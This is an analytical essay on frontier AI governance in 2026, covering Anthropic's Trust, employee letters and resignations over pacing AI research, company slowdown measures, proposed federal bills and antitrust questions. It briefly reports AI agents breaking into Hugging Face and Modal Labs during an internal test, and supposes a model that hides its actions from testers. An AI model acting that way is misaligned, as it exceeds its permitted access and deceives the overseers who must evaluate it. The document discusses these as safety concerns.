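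Zvi's reading of the registration statement supports part of this charge. He found that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI systems help build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has reason to sound like an ordinary business, so the filing shows what Anthropic's leaders told shareholders to expect but may not reliably show what they would do in an emergency.

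Critics of founder control can also point out that shareholders sometimes want more safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, gives the example of Meta, where the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Anthropic's public shareholders could propose a resolution about dangerous models, and the founders could defeat it just as easily.

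Giving founders extra votes is common, though. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is more restrained than many because it divides the power among seven people, who can't choose most of the directors. The seven had stayed together since leaving OpenAI, which made them less likely to check one another, but a serious disagreement about safety could still split them and give Class A holders the deciding vote.

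Whether founder control is safer than investor control therefore depends on what the founders will want in a few years. So far, they have been more worried about AI than most investors. But they may trust their own good intentions too much, or decide that Anthropic has to build a dangerous system because a less careful company otherwise would. Investors could push for the same system to make money. The Trust was supposed to guard against both groups, but it is better protected from investors than from founders.

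### What the Trust has done so far

The appointments are the best-documented part of the Trust's work. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that critics still questioned the structure even as it attracted prominent people. The trustees have put experienced executives on the board, and two of those executives make up its safety and risk committee. Anthropic doesn't publish the directors' votes, so the appointments don't show how directors vote when safety and profit conflict.

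According to loops, Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain decisions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. No one has publicly described the trustees responding to such a notice by asking their directors to intervene.

The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and executives on reducing the risks of AI, reportedly including on limiting the release of a model. If the report is accurate, it is the clearest sign that they discuss particular safety decisions as well as appointments.

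However, it is weak evidence of the Trust's power, because advice doesn't bind the company and executives who already planned to limit a release might have welcomed it. To judge the advice's effect, an outsider would need to know whether the executives changed their plans after hearing from the trustees. The Trust doesn't have to make public filings, so there is no official record to check.

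## July to December 2026: staff letters, resignations and competing bills

While Anthropic's trustees gave their advice in private, employees of AI companies took their worries to the public and to Washington. On July 28, 2026, 1,171 employees published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

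### The July letter

The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They didn't specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down yet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi credits this restraint for the letter's wide support. People could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the danger, even if they thought a slowdown was premature. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua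 Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take.

The 2024 "right to warn" signatories made demands of their employers, but the 2026 signatories addressed the government because they thought no employer could solve the problem alone. A company that slows down by itself may lose customers, staff and investment to rivals, who then build the dangerous system anyway. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each has reason to keep going unless it can trust the others to do the same. The signatories thought countries faced the same problem.

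Many of the employers agreed with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organise. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories included senior executives, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei.

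The July letter put little pressure on the company leaders who signed it. Like the employees who backed SB 1047, its signatories didn't threaten to leave if the government refused. But the letter is good evidence that many of the people who build AI systems are worried.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They thought all this was uncertain, but likely enough to justify preparations that would have little downside if the fears proved exaggerated.

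John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also commented on the letter, and said the companies should start without waiting for the government. Another open letter, dated September 4 and posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the leading companies to negotiate a joint pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it.

### Whether worried staff should stay or leave

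In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons, in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic had but felt they had to get there first because they expected everyone else to behave irresponsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was more hopeful about an agreement between American companies, because the Hugging Face attack had made one easier to imagine, and he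 urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he stayed at the company.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment (releasing a system, finding its faults and strengthening the safeguards). Robinson thought that this approach guaranteed occasional failures and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time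 for trial and error is over’*.

He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted no one to build much more capable systems until new science could ensure that models behave safely when unobserved (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared.

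On October 8, Yoshua Bengio went further and called on employees who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time.

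His confession is a warning to anyone with a comfortable reason to stay. It became more relevant in November, when Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees rich. But a belief can be both self-serving and true, so the reasons for staying still need an answer.

The best of those reasons is that someone has to test the most capable models and argue for delaying them, and only insiders can do that before release. If the careful people leave, the companies will carry on with less careful ones. Amodei adds that hiring can spread safety practices to other companies. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote in his November essay that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Paul Christiano made a similar judgment when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

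The effect of a resignation depends largely on how easily the company can replace the person who leaves. Coxon's job was to make models more capable. His departure slowed Anthropic down a little if few people could do that job as well. If many could, leaving had little effect on the race, but staying would have contributed little too, so "it will happen anyway" is a poor reason for someone like Coxon to remain. A company that loses safety staff, by contrast, may move just as fast and take less care. Bengio's supporters could answer that a company would struggle to release its products or reassure the public without safety staff.

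The two sides also disagree about how useful inside knowledge is. Employees learn about unreleased models and accidents long before outsiders do, but the knowledge is useful only if they can change a decision or warn someone, and both can be difficult. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. Companies have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help criminals, but the dismissals will make other employees more cautious about talking to outside experts.

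People who leave can speak more freely, and the public may find them easier to believe. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up stock that would have begun to vest after six. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He objected to what the race would eventually make it do. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he could describe its habits in more detail, but what he knows will soon be out of date. An employee who stays and criticises the company can be at least as persuasive. Hubinger's reply was arguably worse for Anthropic than the resignation, because he still ran part of its safety research.

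Leaving has also become more practical for some researchers, who could continue their work at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. LawZero is trying to develop a safer kind of AI, and Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million in September (The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). In November Bengio told CBS News that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*We're racing towards huge dangers*). He has an interest in recruiting them, though he had been warning about these risks for years before the grant.

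The case for leaving seems strongest for people whose work makes models more capable. Safety staff have better reason to stay, provided their managers sometimes act on their advice. If the managers never do, Bengio is probably right that safety staff should leave too.

### What the companies did

On September 12, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

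Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began setting up a joint standards body.

Anthropic announced more measures on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research to make later models more capable. It described this wait as an experiment. It had also held back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

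Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated the effects with a computer model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) put the median effect of the training delay at two to three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study the waiting periods, including the longer one that Amodei wants Congress to require.

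| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
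| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

A six-week delay in starting to train a model sets Anthropic back by only a few days, because its other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the delayed model will presumably benefit from better methods once training begins. Waiting periods slow progress more because they interfere with how each model speeds up work on the next, though researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

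These figures are rough. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and the two sets of estimates aren't independent because they use the same model. They also hold only if companies keep the waiting periods in place throughout very rapid progress, which Anthropic hasn't promised to do.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that the delay matters commercially, even if Lifland is right about its effect on safety. A rival could overtake Anthropic in six weeks, and dangerous capabilities would still arrive at nearly the same time. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. By Gould and Bostock's figures, even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year.

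The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic's offer was hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

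Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Evaluators inside the company could check both, but Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that AI companies haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

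### How much the staff's pressure mattered

All these measures came after the July letter, but that doesn't prove the letter caused them. Amodei signed it himself, so the letter and his essays may simply express the same beliefs. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter for his title, but he wrote that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors had convinced him to slow down.

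The training delay is even harder to credit to the critics. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in its October 26 registration statement, before the November essay, and described it as a way to protect its models from theft. Concern about theft may therefore have influenced the decision more than Coxon or Robinson did. Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, before the letter and the resignations.

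There is better evidence that companies influence each other. Altman accepted independent evaluators soon after Amodei committed to them, and presented this as support for Amodei's proposal. The letter most clearly had a direct effect on what companies were willing to say. In its endorsement, OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools to do so (Zvi reproduces the text). Altman told an interviewer much the same that day.

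The government gave the signatories a little of what they wanted. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed both a White House accord calling for evaluators inside AI companies and a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. These fit the letter's request for better governance tools. But Trump had other reasons to talk to China, and no official is known to have credited the letter.

The letter and the resignations probably made it easier for executives to speak openly about slowing down. There is much less evidence that either changed a particular training schedule.

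### Five proposals for a federal law

Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, and by autumn several people were trying to write them into federal law. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Amodei set out a different plan in his November essay. Three members of Congress had their own proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

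The terms below come from Amodei's essay and two news reports, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | Who can block it | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators, who need no licence | The government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |
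| Amodei's November outline | The company, a government agency or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government, through a defined administrative process | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluators under a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government | That the model is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
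| MONITOR Act | Evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | The government, by withholding approval | The developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | That the model is dangerous |

The three proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes hides its actions and might be able to shut down a power grid, but they can't tell how likely it is to try. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would probably lose. Under Amodei's November outline, an agency could decide that the risk was unacceptable without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it.

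Requiring a court's permission protects companies from officials who want to punish them for political reasons. But judges need evidence, and the best evidence that a new kind of AI system is dangerous may be an accident. Amodei tried to address both problems by proposing an administrative process with clear rules. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over judgment calls, since nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

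The proposals also apply at different stages. Amodei's outline covers training and internal use as well as release. That matters for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

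The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and a Republican colleague introduced in July, would have put one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and permanently barred states from making their own rules. Zvi worried in *AI #179 Part 2* that if that official took no interest, nobody else could act. None of the three congressional proposals would now override stronger state laws, so California could still enforce SB 53.

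Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's leaked draft because it would have overridden some state laws, and said it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft also seemed to retreat from the framework Anthropic had published in June. In that framework, the company said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

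After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He also called for licensed testers. The critics can reasonably claim some credit for his position on state laws, since Anthropic responded to the complaint before it changed its terms. It is less clear why Amodei's other terms were stricter than the draft's.

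Some members of Congress think none of this goes far enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill passing. However, Stanton (2026) expects that the White House may be unreceptive, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strong law would probably need many Republican votes.

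### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has long argued that Anthropic wants regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025 he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can bear the cost of lawyers, audits and long delays that would ruin a small competitor.

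In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a new body to test models before release, which he said Amodei and Hassabis supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China overtook the United States. He also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

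Sacks had a point about who benefits, since a slowdown that applied to every American company could protect the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, from being overtaken. The leaked draft also included protection from some state laws, which a self-interested company would want.

The accusation fits Amodei's November terms less well. A company trying to shield itself would be unlikely to ask to remain subject to state regulation and ordinary lawsuits, or to invite the government to block its models. The waiting period would most restrict the developer with the most capable model, and could help competitors catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as the original FRONTIER Act did by limiting its full licensing scheme to developers with very large revenue and spending on AI.

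Amodei could have a commercial interest in some of these rules and still be right about the danger. Coxon, who had no stock to protect and was attacking Anthropic at the time, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

### Slowing down together without breaking antitrust law

AI companies can stop racing each other by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If four carmakers agreed to delay their next models, customers could complain that they had lost the benefits of competition. A court might see an agreement to delay AI models in much the same way, even if the companies made it to prevent a disaster.

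In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

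The subscribers will need to show more than a shared opinion. Competitors can legally say in public that their industry is moving too fast, and each can slow down for its own reasons, but they risk breaking the law if they commit to one another to do so. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait are legally safer because it adopted them alone. A joint promise to wait 60 days would be much riskier, although it would do more to slow the race.

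In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could be abused, since executives who meet to discuss dangerous models could also discuss prices or which customers to pursue. Guidance is easier to withdraw and can specify what companies may discuss, such as the results of safety tests.

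But guidance mainly describes what the government's own lawyers will do. Private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue, and a judge wouldn't have to follow the regulators' view. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress and wouldn't need to make promises to each other.
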